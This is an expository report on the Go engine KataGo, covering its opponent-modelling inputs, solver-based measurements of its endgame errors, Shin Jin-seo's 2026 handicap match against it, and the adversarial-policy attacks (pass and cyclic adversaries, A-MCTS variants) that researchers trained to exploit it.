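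The narrow top is a hypothesis with less support. For each game, the team built about 1,000 agents by varying the depth and random seeds of two standard search methods, and added some that tried to lose. The results had the predicted shape in all the real games they tested, but they tested Go only on very small boards, and on the 3×3 board even the strongest agents had some styles that countered one another. These agents differ mainly in how far they look ahead, so a sample of them is unlikely to include a player that is weak in general but reliably beats one particular opponent, like those Wang and colleagues later trained against KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm told to beat a given opponent may find a very weak strategy that does so, and they suspect that non-transitivity affects algorithms more than it affects people.

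### KataGo against an exact solver

No one can compute perfect play for a whole game of Go, but some endgames can be solved exactly. When safe stones divide the remaining territory into separate small areas, a solver can analyse each area alone and combine the results. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used such a solver to measure how often KataGo keeps a provable win.

Husna and Müller began with 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play. The solver played out perfect games from altered versions of nine problems, which gave 126 positions, and variations on another problem gave 371 more. Husna and Müller tested a strong KataGo network and a much smaller one, both with and without search.

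On the original 22 problems, which usually have only one or two correct moves, the strong network found a correct move 58.2 per cent of the time without search and 73.6 per cent with 100 visits. On the 126 positions from perfect games, the rates were 94.3 and 98.3 per cent. Many of those positions have between four and ten winning moves, and the positions get easier as the games go on.

Husna and Müller then had KataGo, using 500 visits per move, play the positions out against the solver. KataGo kept the win in 90.8 per cent of the matches from the perfect-game set and in all the matches from the 371 variations. The 90.8 per cent is lower than the 98.3 per cent for single moves because one mistake is enough to lose a game that would be won by half a point. If KataGo erred independently on 1.7 per cent of its moves, it would lose about a tenth of its won games within six moves.

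The result is useful because the right answers to the problems are certain, so the errors can't be a matter of opinion. But the 90.8 per cent is not an estimate of how well KataGo plays endgames in general. The problems come from a book of hard compositions, the margin is as small as it can be, and few human opponents could exploit the mistakes.

More search fixed only some of these errors. Husna and Müller doubled the limit ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The small network improved steadily but reached only about 60 per cent on the hard problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. In one problem it picked a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one with a longer search. The estimated win rates of the losing moves stayed high throughout, so a real engine made the same blind-spot error as in the trap example.

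KataGo made the opposite error in another problem, rating every move below 40 per cent when White had only one winning move, at K1. After 25,600 visits, it was spending nearly all of its search on a losing move. Many of the mistakes that Husna and Müller found involve long corridors of territory with similar values. The network has not learned which corridor is worth slightly more, and it often chooses a simple capture that is worth slightly less.

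A predicted win rate below 40 per cent for K1 is wrong as a minimax value, but it might be a fair forecast of a game between two copies of KataGo, because a copy that started with K1 could still go wrong in a later corridor. Husna and Müller did not have KataGo play itself from these positions, so their results can't show whether the network misjudges its copies or correctly expects them to blunder. They propose measuring errors in the win rate as future work.

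The win-or-loss target may also explain why the strong network sometimes chose winning moves that were not the best ones in Husna and Müller's data. The solver can often identify a move with the best incentive, one that improves the position more than any other. In such positions from the perfect games, the strong network with 100 visits chose a winning move 97.6 per cent of the time, but the best move only 85 per cent of the time. In the variations, the figures were 100 and 73.8 per cent. KataGo's main training target records who won, so it does little to train the network to distinguish between two winning moves. Husna and Müller did not run experiments to confirm this explanation.

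In a later study of smaller games, *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) compared self-play results directly with perfect play. They trained an AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four, which has an exact solver, and examined 60 games that it played against itself. The games contained 814 positions in which the player to move was losing with perfect play. In 117 of these, or 14.4 per cent, that player went on to win because the opposing copy failed to punish the mistake. In a training game, each of those 117 positions would have received a target of +1, although its minimax value was −1.

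The program agreed with the solver on 78.5 per cent of the moves in its own games, but on only 33 of 56 positions (58.9 per cent) that Kong and colleagues generated with random moves. This fits the idea that a network is less reliable in positions that don't arise when copies of it play each other, although the sample is small and the random positions may have been harder. The solver also prefers faster wins, so it probably counted some slower winning moves as mistakes. The 14.4 per cent figure doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on which side was winning. But that figure comes from three training runs on a game far smaller than Go, so it can't be used to estimate how often KataGo's copies fail to punish each other's mistakes.

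## What KataGo is told about its opponent

KataGo's win rate is a forecast of a game between two copies of itself. But its network has several inputs and outputs besides the basic ones, and any of them could carry information about a different opponent. The test for each one is to keep the board fixed, change who is playing and see whether the output changes.

### The output that predicts the reply

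KataGo has one output that looks very much like an opponent model. On its own turn, the policy network produces two sets of probabilities from the same position, one for the move KataGo is about to make and one for the opponent's move after that. For the second set, training adds this term to the quantity it tries to make small:

−0.15 × Σ π_opp(m) log p_opp(m).

Here p_opp(m) is the probability the network gives to the reply m, and π_opp(m) is roughly the share of visits m received in the opponent's search one turn later. Wu weights this term at 0.15 and the term for the engine's own move at 1.

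The opponent in those games was another copy of KataGo, so the output learns to predict KataGo's own replies. Its predictions are vaguer than the ordinary policy network's because it makes them before KataGo has moved. Suppose that in a certain kind of position KataGo plays A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, and that a copy always answers A with X and B with Y. The reply output can at best give X 60 per cent and Y 40 per cent. The ordinary network is given the board after A has been played, so it can give X nearly 100 per cent. The search uses the ordinary network to predict replies, and Wu states that the engine never uses the reply output in play.

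Wu added the output because a network that has to predict more about each game tends to learn faster. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu had already found this benefit in Darkforest, a Facebook program that learned from human games. When Wu left the output out of a two-day training run, KataGo needed about 30 per cent more training to reach the same strength. The output fails the test because its prediction for a given position is the same whoever the opponent is.

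### Move history, rules and komi

The network also receives the locations of the last five moves. Three of these are the opponent's, so this input depends on how the opponent plays, and a strange move by the opponent can change the network's predictions. KataGo's example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, has an option to limit the effect of "bad or bogus move sequences" on those predictions. The option is on by default when people analyse games and off when KataGo plays.

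In principle, KataGo could predict different replies from someone who has just played badly. But the network learned what follows an odd move from games between copies of itself, including some games with random moves. The move history it receives also covers only the last five moves, so two people who reach the same position by the same last five moves get identical predictions, even if one is a professional and the other got there by luck.

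The rules and komi are also inputs, but they change what counts as a win rather than who is playing. If komi rises from 7.5 points to 20, Black needs more territory, but the network still evaluates positions as if both players were copies of KataGo. Wu gave Black free moves at the start of 5 per cent of KataGo's training games, up to three on a full-sized board. In nine out of ten of these games, the program adjusted komi to make the game fair. In the rest, one training game in 200, Black kept the whole advantage and White was no stronger a player than Black. These games mainly taught the network that White loses from such positions.

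The settings file also contains two rules for responding to opponents' habits, each written by a programmer after someone noticed the habit. One, on by default in play, counters mirror Go, in which a player copies each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. The other, off by default, keeps KataGo out of a long opening sequence that some of its networks misjudge and that certain rival programs play all the time.

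### The playout advantage

The exception in the standard engine is an input called the playout advantage, which Wu introduced in January 2020. He explained it that month in *KataGo new run* on a Go forum, posting as lightvector. In a small share of self-play games, one copy searches more than the other, up to eight times as much. The stronger copy starts at a disadvantage, either because Black has handicap stones or because komi favours the other side. The input records which side searches more and by how much.

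Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two equal copies of KataGo would each win half their games from either of two positions, one quiet and one full of unsettled fights. When one copy searches much more, it wins 55 per cent of games from the quiet position and 70 per cent from the unsettled one. The value network can learn this difference because its input distinguishes these games from ordinary ones. The stronger side's search then favours unsettled positions, and its policy network learns to copy the search. The weaker side wins 45 per cent of the quiet games but only 30 per cent of the unsettled ones, so it learns to prefer quiet positions, and each side trains against the other's improvements.

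When KataGo later gives someone a handicap, the search works as usual, and neither side's simulated moves get fewer visits. The playout advantage input marks KataGo as the stronger side on its own turns in the tree and the opponent as the weaker side on theirs. The network therefore gives different priors and win rates for the two players. This input passes the test because changing it changes the network's output even when the board stays the same.

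This is still a narrow description of an opponent. lightvector points out that the weaker copy always tries to play its best, and that even with few visits it is stronger than most high-ranking amateurs. The network has learned to play against a very good player who reads less deeply than it does, but not against someone who misunderstands the opening or panics in a fight.

The input also depends on the terms of the game, because KataGo never measures the opponent's strength. By default, KataGo infers from the handicap or komi whether it must be the stronger or weaker player, according to *gtp_example.cfg*. A beginner and a professional who take the same handicap therefore get the same value. Users can instead set a fixed value between −3 and 3, where each unit represents a doubling of the search. The automatic setting defaults to 0.045, which, judging by its name, is a cap per point of the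 opponent's lead. Taken literally, this allows about 0.8 doublings against an opponent who is 18 points ahead, as if KataGo searched about 1.75 times as much as the opponent.

When KataGo receives handicap stones, the value is negative and KataGo plays more solidly. According to the release notes under KataGo's *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*, this should make it much stronger as Black, but it would probably work better for the user to tune the value to a specific opponent and time limit.

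Wu regards this as a fairly minor adaptation to weaker players. Because one network plays both sides, the weaker side soon learns any specific trick that works too well for the stronger side, and the trick stops working. This leaves a general preference for positions where a copy with less search would go wrong. Wu finds it interesting that weaker humans often go wrong in the same positions. But the method does not adapt to any particular opponent or account for habits that nearly all human players share. Wu says he has no hard data, but his impression is that professionals and top amateurs are better than KataGo at giving much weaker players handicaps of more than six stones.

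The training changed KataGo's style. Earlier versions began handicap games by invading all four corners at the 3-3 point, three lines in from each edge. The new version stopped doing this in handicap games, although it still tended to play the move in even games. Wu guessed that the invasion settles the corner too quickly and makes the game easier for a weaker opponent.

### When every move loses to a copy

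Handicap games cause a second problem, which would exist even if the engine were only trying to beat a copy of itself. If White gives several stones to an equally strong player, nearly every move loses for White, so the value network rates these moves close to −1. Baudiš (2011) reports that tree search chooses moves badly in such positions because the differences between moves are small compared with the noise in the estimates. The policy network's priors then largely decide the move, and the network learned them mostly from closer games.

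Any remaining differences in the win rates measure how often a copy of the engine, playing as the opponent, would lose a won game. If the copy loses 0.3 per cent of the time after move A and 0.2 per cent after move B, an engine that maximises its win rate prefers A, even though a human opponent might go wrong far more often after B.

The usual remedy is to give the engine a reason to care about points. Morandin, Amato and colleagues, in *SAI*, built a Go program whose network estimates the win rate for every possible komi at once:

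win rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d + x))).

Here d is the player's expected lead in points after komi, x is an imaginary bonus, and β sets how sharply the win rate changes with each point. Suppose White is 18 points behind and β is 0.3. Move A keeps the deficit at 18 points and move B lets it grow to 20. The real win rates are 0.45 and 0.25 per cent, a difference that is hard to detect in a noisy search. With an imaginary bonus of 18 points, the win rates would be 50 and 35 per cent.

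SAI averages the win rate over a range of bonuses. At its strongest normal setting, the range runs from zero to the bonus that would make the current position even, which gives 12.8 per cent for A and 8.1 for B. The gap is now more than 20 times as large. Morandin and colleagues fix the range at the root because, if it were reset at each deeper position, a blunder in an imagined line would lead to a larger bonus, which would partly hide the damage. They tested the method on a 7×7 board, where it produced very strong players, but results on a full-sized board could differ.

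KataGo adds a reward for points directly to the result. Wu defines its goal as

(+1 for a win or −1 for a loss) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b),

where x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, and b is the width of the board. The constant c was 0.4 for most of the main training run. In a lost game, finishing five points better than expected still adds about 0.07 on a full-sized board, so KataGo has a reason to play good moves. Finishing 50 points better adds about 0.31, less than five times as much. Wu chose a curve that flattens in this way so that the engine would prefer likely small gains to unlikely large ones.

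This makes KataGo's play more sensible, but doesn't help it judge which risky moves a particular opponent will answer badly. Suppose White is 18 points behind and can either gain five points for certain or set a trap. The trap gains 30 points and wins the game if Black misses the refutation, but loses five points otherwise. Under KataGo's formula, the trap is better if Black misses the refutation more than about 6 per cent of the time. If a copy of KataGo would miss it only 1 per cent of the time, KataGo takes the five points. It makes the same choice against a person who would miss it 20 per cent of the time, and so gives up a 20 per cent chance of winning.

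Copies of KataGo take risks against each other when they are behind, and the risks KataGo takes are the ones that might work against a copy. One extra stone at the start is worth about 14 points, but according to KataGo's release notes, older networks estimated the lead at about 20 because the side that was behind lost around six more points on average by taking chances. Wu then trained a separate output to estimate the lead as the number of points that would make the game fair, and KataGo now displays that figure.

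### Shin Jin-seo's match

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. Shin took Black with two handicap stones, and White received only half a point of komi, giving Shin a head start of about 18.5 points. He won the series 2–1. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not search while Shin was thinking.

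The broadcast showed Shin with a 99 per cent win rate at the start of a two-stone game, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, but he lost the first game. With its second move, KataGo approached one of his corner stones from three spaces away, which human players seldom do. Shin told reporters that the move may have lost KataGo about a point but made his month of preparation useless. Son, who covered the game, writes that the displayed win rate first favoured KataGo when Shin tried to split its groups with Black's 103rd move. Shin resigned after 245 moves.

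There is better evidence than one loss that the 99 per cent was a poor forecast for a human player. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, Shin put his chances below 10 per cent if the game turned into a fight and at 60 to 70 per cent if he could reach the endgame. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Frank Lantz in *Go lives*, says that a rival program, FineArt, wins around 90 per cent of its online games against professionals who take two stones. If two stones gave a professional a 99 per cent chance, FineArt would win only about one game in a hundred, though the comparison is rough because those online games are fast and casual.

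The gap makes sense if the displayed win rate was for a copy of KataGo playing in Shin's place. Television commentators commonly use KataGo, and its automatic handicap adjustment doesn't change the win rates shown in analysis programs. With those settings, the estimate assumes that Black will protect an 18-point lead as well as KataGo would. It leaves out the difference in strength, which is the main reason Shin was given two stones.

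The exact setting of KataGo's handicap adjustment, the playout advantage, during the match is uncertain, and the best available account is second-hand. Morse told Lantz that KataGo was less aggressive than it should be in a handicap game because its handicap features were "tuned down a little bit", which could mean a smaller value or none at all. Elsewhere in the interview he says that KataGo was playing without the playout advantage, and that the match's sponsors talked afterwards about switching on handicap mode the following year. But the strange approach in game 1 had made him suspect that the playout advantage was on, because he considers such a move extremely rare without it. The match is therefore weak evidence about how well the playout advantage works against a top professional.

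In game 2, the players followed a known opening sequence for more than 50 moves and settled about a quarter of the board. Shin won by 4.5 points. Korea JoongAng Daily says KataGo opened with the sequence, while International Business Times says Shin steered the game into it and chose a complicated variation. Yangcheng Evening News identifies the sequence as Mi Yuting's flying dagger, apparently the one that the option in KataGo's settings file can exclude.

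Morse thinks KataGo rated this corner as difficult for Shin and had no input indicating that a human opponent could have memorised the answers. The playout advantage, whether or not it was on, doesn't account for such preparation. A copy of KataGo with little search has to find each move with its network and a short look-ahead, so a long, sharp sequence is dangerous for it. A professional may have studied the same sequence for years, with KataGo's help, and may find it easier than a quiet position with several reasonable moves.

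Shin won game 3 by 11.5 points, and the displayed win rate never fell below 95 per cent. Afterwards he told The Korea Times that the engine's weakness seemed to be that it was "too perfect", because it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. An engine that assumes its opponent will find the refutation would play like this, and KataGo's preference for small, likely gains in points would have the same effect. A low or disabled playout advantage could also explain it. Morse believes handicap mode would have made the fighting in game 2 harder for Shin and might have won KataGo the game. Three games are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and Shin said he could not claim to beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

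### Human ranks and chess ratings

Wu suggested that a stronger handicap player could start by learning from the millions of human games available online. In 2024, KataGo's developers released a network trained on human games to imitate human moves. It takes the players' ranks as input, from near-beginner to strong amateur, and can also imitate professionals of a chosen period. Its predicted move for the same position changes with the rank, and the user can enter a different rank for each side.

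People mostly use this network to make KataGo play like a human or to see which moves players of a given rank tend to choose. But the search can also be set to use some of its visits on the replies that the human network predicts for the opponent. This goes further than the playout advantage because the predictions are based on the moves of human players, although they describe a typical player of that rank, not the particular opponent. KataGo's ordinary value network, which learned from self-play, still evaluates the resulting positions. KataGo could therefore predict a human mistake correctly and still misjudge how well that person would play afterwards.

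Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine based on AlphaZero's design, changes the evaluation instead. Its network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss between equal players. A setting called contempt lets the user enter a rating advantage over the opponent, and the engine adjusts the three chances to match that rating gap. This matters most when a draw is likely. Against a much weaker player, the engine values a level position with plenty of play left more than one that is heading for a draw, so it avoids simplifying. The setting doesn't change the priors, so the search starts with the same predicted replies whether the opponent is a grandmaster or a club player.

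## How an attacker models the engine it plays

KataGo has no setting that describes a particular opponent. An attacker can model KataGo much more closely than KataGo models its opponents, because KataGo is public and anyone can run its network to see which moves it rates highest in any position.

### Winning without playing well

The method comes from work on simulated robots. Researchers already knew that small changes to a trained network's input could make it fail, but a player in a contest can't normally directly change what its opponent observes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) whether a player could cause the same kind of failure just by how it moved. They took humanoid robots that had learned zero-sum games by self-play and trained an adversarial policy to beat each one.

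The adversaries won reliably, although their movements looked random and uncoordinated. They caused very different activity inside the victims' networks than normal opponents did. Further training protected a victim against the adversary it had faced, but when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that worked.

These robots played below human level, and small changes in a robot's movements are often enough to make it lose. Go engines choose from a list of separate moves and play far better than people, so they could have been much harder to attack.

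### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues adapted the attack to Go and called their training method victim-play. The adversary learns much as AlphaZero does, except that its opponent in every training game is a fixed version of KataGo. Because the victim doesn't learn, the game becomes a single-player problem whose best strategy is a best response to that victim.

The adversary can submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it can't read the network's parameters, so it starts with random parameters rather than a copy of KataGo's. Wang and colleagues thought a random start would also encourage it to look for weaknesses, whereas a copy might just become a stronger Go player. The adversary learns only from positions where it is to move, because learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

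A random network loses almost every game against KataGo, so the result alone gives it little to learn from. The adversary uses KataGo's training code, which also trains it to predict the score and who will own each point, so it can learn something from a loss. It also starts against weaker opponents. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, and the first adversary began by playing one from about a quarter of the way through. It moved on to a later network whenever it was winning more than half its games, and its sixth and last opponent was the strongest network then available. In a second training run, Wang and colleagues also increased the amount of search the victim used.

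An adversary with a high win rate against KataGo might just be better at Go. To show that it was exploiting a weakness, Wang and colleagues looked for a non-transitive result, in which a third player loses to KataGo but beats the adversary. They also tracked how much computation they used, because anyone could beat KataGo by training a similar program for longer.

### Predicting the victim with its own network

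The adversary searches before each move, so it has to predict KataGo's replies. Its own networks would predict them badly because it plays very differently from KataGo. Adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS) instead takes the replies from KataGo, the victim. The simplest version is A-MCTS-S (S for "sample").

| | Ordinary search | A-MCTS-S |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher's turn | Move with the largest V(c) + α P(c) √N / (1 + n(c)) | Same formula, using the adversary's networks |
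| Opponent's turn | Reply with the smallest V(c) − α P(c) √N / (1 + n(c)) | Random draw from the victim's policy network |
| Positions counted in the averages and visits | All | Adversary's turns and finished games |

If the victim's network gives one reply a 70 per cent probability and another 30 per cent, the search follows the first on about seven passes in ten, however good the replies turn out to be. The last row of the table fits how the adversary trains. The adversary's value network learns only from positions where the adversary is to move, so its estimates for the victim's turns would probably be poor.

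In the earlier example, a trap wins unless the opponent finds one refutation. If the victim's policy network plays that refutation 1 per cent of the time, then out of 1,000 passes through the trap, A-MCTS-S sends about 10 to the refutation, worth −1, and 990 to replies that lose for the victim, worth +1. The average is (990 − 10) / 1,000 = +0.98, so the adversary sets the trap. An ordinary search with the same value estimates would send nearly all later passes to the refutation once it had tried it. The average would fall towards −1, and the search would choose the safe draw.

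As the number of visits grows, ordinary search therefore approaches the result against a perfect opponent, while A-MCTS-S approaches the best possible result against this victim, provided the victim plays directly from its policy network.

Drawing the opponent's replies directly from a model is risky when the model is wrong. Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022) rejected this as too brittle for *BRExIt*, their method for training programs against known opponents. They use the opponent model only to set the priors on the opponent's turns, so the search can still move to a stronger reply. In the trap example, giving the refutation a prior of 1 per cent would delay the search, but with enough visits it would find the refutation and avoid the trap. Using the model only for priors is safer if the model is poor, but it misses a win if the model is right.

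When KataGo also searches, both players use its policy network in their search trees. The adversary uses the network only to predict KataGo's moves, which the network was trained to choose, while KataGo also uses it to predict the adversary's moves.

### Predicting a victim that searches

Rotating and reflecting a Go board gives eight equivalent positions, and KataGo's network gives slightly different outputs for them. Even without search, KataGo averages the outputs for several of these positions. A-MCTS-S leaves out this averaging. A-MCTS-S++ includes it, which makes each prediction take up to eight times as much computation. When Wang and colleagues compared the two in a later attack, the more exact A-MCTS-S++ did no better.

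The error is much larger when the victim searches. Suppose the victim's policy network alone would play the refutation only 1 per cent of the time, but with search the victim finds it 95 per cent of the time. The trap is then worth −0.90, but A-MCTS-S still values it at +0.98 and chooses a move that will probably lose. More passes won't correct this, because every pass draws from the same wrong probabilities.

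The recursive version, A-MCTS-R, corrects it by running a full KataGo search every time KataGo is to move in the adversary's tree. If the simulated search uses the victim's settings, it gives the right move probabilities, but the move in the actual game may still differ because KataGo's search is partly random. The simulation also reproduces KataGo's predictions of the adversary's moves, which assume that the adversary plays like KataGo, so the adversary can find moves that KataGo's search would overlook. A-MCTS-R takes so much computation that, in the later attack, Wang and colleagues found it impractical to test beyond 128 victim visits.

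Wang and colleagues also proposed A-MCTS-VM (for "victim model"), a version that needs less computation. It would further train a copy of KataGo's network to predict the moves KataGo makes against the adversary. If KataGo searched in those games, the copy could learn some of the effects of search and still predict a move with one evaluation of the network. It would also learn from the strange positions the adversary creates, which seldom occur in KataGo's own training. But copying the network requires access to its parameters. An attacker without them could train a predictor from scratch, though this would take many games. Similar imitation in simulated control tasks took tens of millions of time steps, and Wang and colleagues expected Go to need more.

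Even in the simplest version, most of the computation in the adversary's search probably goes into predicting KataGo's replies. The adversary's own network is small, and running the network of the largest KataGo victim once takes about 48 times as much computation.

### The pass-adversary

The first attack used A-MCTS-S with 600 visits per move against KataGo without search. The resulting program, the pass-adversary, won 1,047 of 1,048 games. It trained for the equivalent of 20.4 days on one graphics processor, about 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search is about as strong as a weak professional.

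In a typical game, the adversary takes one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. KataGo could capture these stones, but it passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary's corner counts in full because it contains no enemy stones, while KataGo gets no points for the much larger area that still contains the adversary's stones.

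KataGo's value network predicted wins in games that KataGo was about to lose. Wang and colleagues examined 250 games, 247 of which KataGo lost after passing. After KataGo's last move, the network always put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's much smaller network put the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6 per cent, close to the 98.8 per cent of games it won. Neural networks can therefore learn to judge these positions, and Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo failed because such games are very unlike the ones it plays against itself.

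KataGo played these games without search, so it did not explicitly predict the adversary's replies. The assumption that its opponent plays as it does could affect its play only through its training.

The adversary had specialised in this one opponent. As it improved against the latest KataGo network, its win rate against the older, weaker network it had started with fell to about 22 per cent. An adversary trained against the older network showed the opposite pattern. Human amateurs beat the pass-adversary, which completes the non-transitive cycle.

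Some versions of KataGo had flaws so large that an attacker didn't need a model of it. Without search, the older network lost every game to a program that played random legal moves. The latest network, playing Black, lost 45 per cent of its games to a program that played random moves as close to the edge as possible. These simple attacks won mostly because of komi, and none worked well once KataGo had four visits per move. The pass-adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

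### What an accurate model is worth

The pass-adversary had trained only against KataGo without search. To test the effect of an outdated model of KataGo, Wang and colleagues gave KataGo 8 visits per move and the adversary 200. The adversary won 15.3 per cent of games using A-MCTS-S, which still modelled KataGo as playing without search, and 87.8 per cent using A-MCTS-R, which simulated the 8-visit search.

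The adversary's networks were the same in both tests, so the gap of 72.5 percentage points came from the search. A-MCTS-R uses far more computation than A-MCTS-S, but Wang and colleagues found that giving A-MCTS-S more visits did not raise its win rate. This is good evidence that the improvement came from predicting KataGo correctly rather than from the extra computation.

The gap makes sense given how the attack works. KataGo's search only has to try its own pass followed by the adversary's to find that passing is a mistake. The two passes end the game in the tree, so the search can score it exactly under the rules. Eight visits are often enough, but not in every position. A-MCTS-R can identify the positions where an 8-visit search still passes. A-MCTS-S predicts a pass wherever the policy network favours one, so it may give up chances elsewhere to reach a position where KataGo's search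 avoids the pass.

The benefit disappears quickly as KataGo searches more. At 16 visits, even the recursive version won only 8 per cent of games, and from 32 visits the adversary could not exploit KataGo at all. A correct model is useful only if the victim still has a weakness and the adversary's own networks can steer the game towards it. The gain also depends on the adversary. With an early version of the later attack, A-MCTS-R did better than A-MCTS-S, but the final version already won so often that accurate simulation added nothing at up to 128 victim visits. The 72.5-point gain therefore applies only to one adversary at one level of search.

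### The dispute over the rules

KataGo would have won these games under the human custom of removing dead stones before counting. Some critics suspected that KataGo passed because it had learned this custom or because someone had turned on a setting for it, which would mean the adversary won only on a technicality.

Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. It trains with many rule sets, and the rules in these games were at least as common in training as any other set. Wu estimated that they made up a few per cent of the training data, or 10 to 20 per cent if one includes rule sets that differ only in ways irrelevant to the attack. KataGo has options that make it play more like a human, including one that encourages it to pass when the game is nearly over, but Wang and colleagues had disabled them. They ran most of their games with a command, meant for matches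 between programs, that doesn't support those options.

This answers the objection that KataGo was playing by different rules from its opponent, but it doesn't show that KataGo had much practice with such positions. Even a small search usually avoids the fatal pass, so the policy network would probably have learned to avoid it too if self-play had produced enough of these games. The first attack shows that self-play left a large gap in the network's judgement, but people seldom run KataGo without search, so the attack gives little reason to worry about KataGo at normal settings.

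### Banning the pass

Wang and colleagues then hard-coded a defence into KataGo. After the search, it removes passing from the candidate moves unless KataGo has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory, the area that stays safe from capture even if KataGo keeps passing. The defence also stops KataGo from playing inside that territory, where it could fill its own liberties and eventually lose the stones.

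With this rule in place, KataGo won all 1,600 test games against the pass-adversary, which confirms that it had been losing because it passed early. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. Against a copy without the rule, it won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 when both sides had 2,048 visits. But the rule makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided, which is tedious for human opponents.

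The defence also created a new weakness. In a position called seki, opposing groups share their last liberties, and whichever side plays there first loses its stones, so neither should. In one example, KataGo as Black wins by 8.5 points if it passes, but the defended version isn't allowed to pass, so it plays in the seki and loses by 25.5. Wang and colleagues found this flaw by training another adversary against the defended engine, starting from an early KataGo network. That adversary won by repeatedly setting up such positions, but it lost to KataGo without the defence.

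The ban changes which moves KataGo may play, but not its predictions of the opponent. When Wang and colleagues repeated the original attack on the defended engine, again training the adversary from a random network, it learned to win by capturing large cyclic groups instead. That attack also works against KataGo without the defence and with far more search.

### A similar attack on AlphaZero

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) independently developed nearly the same method in *Approximate Exploitability*. They wanted to measure how badly a program can do against an opponent designed to beat it, in games too large for an exact calculation. Their program trains against a fixed opponent and uses that opponent's policy for the opponent's moves in its search. They call the result an approximate best response. The method also works in games with hidden cards, where the search has to estimate which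 cards the opponent holds, but that step is unnecessary in Go.

The victims were two programs trained by AlphaZero's method, both using 800 simulations per move. Like A-MCTS-S, the attacker's search modelled the victim using only its policy network, so it underestimated a victim that also searched. The attacker could still train its networks on the results of games against the real victim.

Timbers and colleagues first trained an attacker directly against each version. It won about 20 per cent of its games against the standard version, whose value network learned from final results, and about 40 per cent against a version whose value network learned from estimates 25 steps ahead. They then tried a curriculum that started with a victim using one simulation and raised the number in stages to 800, which brought the attacker's win rate to around 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues read the graph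 of those results as showing a win rate of 90 per cent against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent at 800 simulations.

Nobody outside the company can play against this AlphaZero replica, so its strength is uncertain. Wang and colleagues placed it anywhere from the top 300 human players to slightly above the best, depending on which programs they used for comparison. These estimates chain together results between different programs, assuming that if one program beats a second and the second beats a third, the first will also beat the third. The attacks show that this assumption can fail.

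### Why a win rate gives only a lower bound

An adversary trained against a victim may not be a best response to it. If a is the adversary, b a best response and π the victim, then U(a, π) ≤ U(b, π), so the adversary's result minus the minimax value is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

Suppose the adversary plays Black and White equally often and there are no draws. The minimax values for the two colours then cancel out, so the adversary's average score is a lower bound on the engine's exploitability. With a win worth +1 and a loss −1, an adversary that wins a share w of its games averages w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1. For the pass-adversary against KataGo without search, this is about 0.998. The largest possible value is 1, so a better adversary could score only slightly higher. Against AlphaZero at 800 simulations, a win rate of 65 per cent gives 0.30, so the true exploitability could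 be anything from 0.30 to 1.

A poor model of the victim can make the lower bound on exploitability useless. Against KataGo with 8 visits, A-MCTS-S won 15.3 per cent of games. This gives a bound of −0.69, which is uninformative because exploitability is never below zero. A-MCTS-R gives a bound of 0.76 for the same victim. Timbers and colleagues note that an inaccurate model weakens the attack but leaves the bound valid, because it comes from games against the real victim.

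Timbers and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero. The version that learned from estimates 25 steps ahead won about 77 per cent of its games against the standard one, but lost to its attacker twice as often as the standard one lost to its own. They concluded that the stronger version was more exploitable. But a perfect player would win at least half its games when playing both colours, and neither attacker did, so both lower bounds on exploitability are below zero. The results suggest that the stronger version was easier to attack with that amount of training, but they don't establish which version is more exploitable. The much higher win rate achieved with the curriculum shows that the first attackers were far from a best response.

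In some versions of poker, researchers can calculate the best response to an opponent exactly and measure how far a trained attacker falls short of it. Timbers and colleagues tested their method in two-player limit Texas hold'em against an opponent that acts at random. On the scale they use, the exact best response wins 8,800. Their trained attacker won 7,960, and an older method built for poker won 5,690. No such exact figure exists for KataGo or AlphaZero, so a failed attack may only mean that the attacker needed more training or a better model of the engine.

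## The cyclic attack and its causes

After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, they repeated their attack and produced a program they call the cyclic-adversary. It beats KataGo by capturing a cyclic group, a connected chain of stones that closes into a loop. The attack often works even when KataGo searches for more than an hour per move. But most amateur Go players would beat the cyclic-adversary, and even someone who has played for only a few months might save the stones that KataGo loses.

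### One game from start to finish

Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert player, describes a typical game in *Game analysis*, a page on the team's website. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the ban on early passes. An earlier version of the final adversary played White with 600 visits per move.

White opened badly. By move 9, KataGo, playing Black, estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 per cent, and Pelrine thinks a human in a high-level match would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, White began building a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones were dead. White played most of its other moves close to the edge, which left the centre to Black.

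At move 74, White began using the "dead" stones. KataGo's stones around the square gradually joined into a ring, and over more than 100 moves White surrounded the ring from outside. Pelrine suspects that KataGo left many of these moves unanswered because it was already so strong there.

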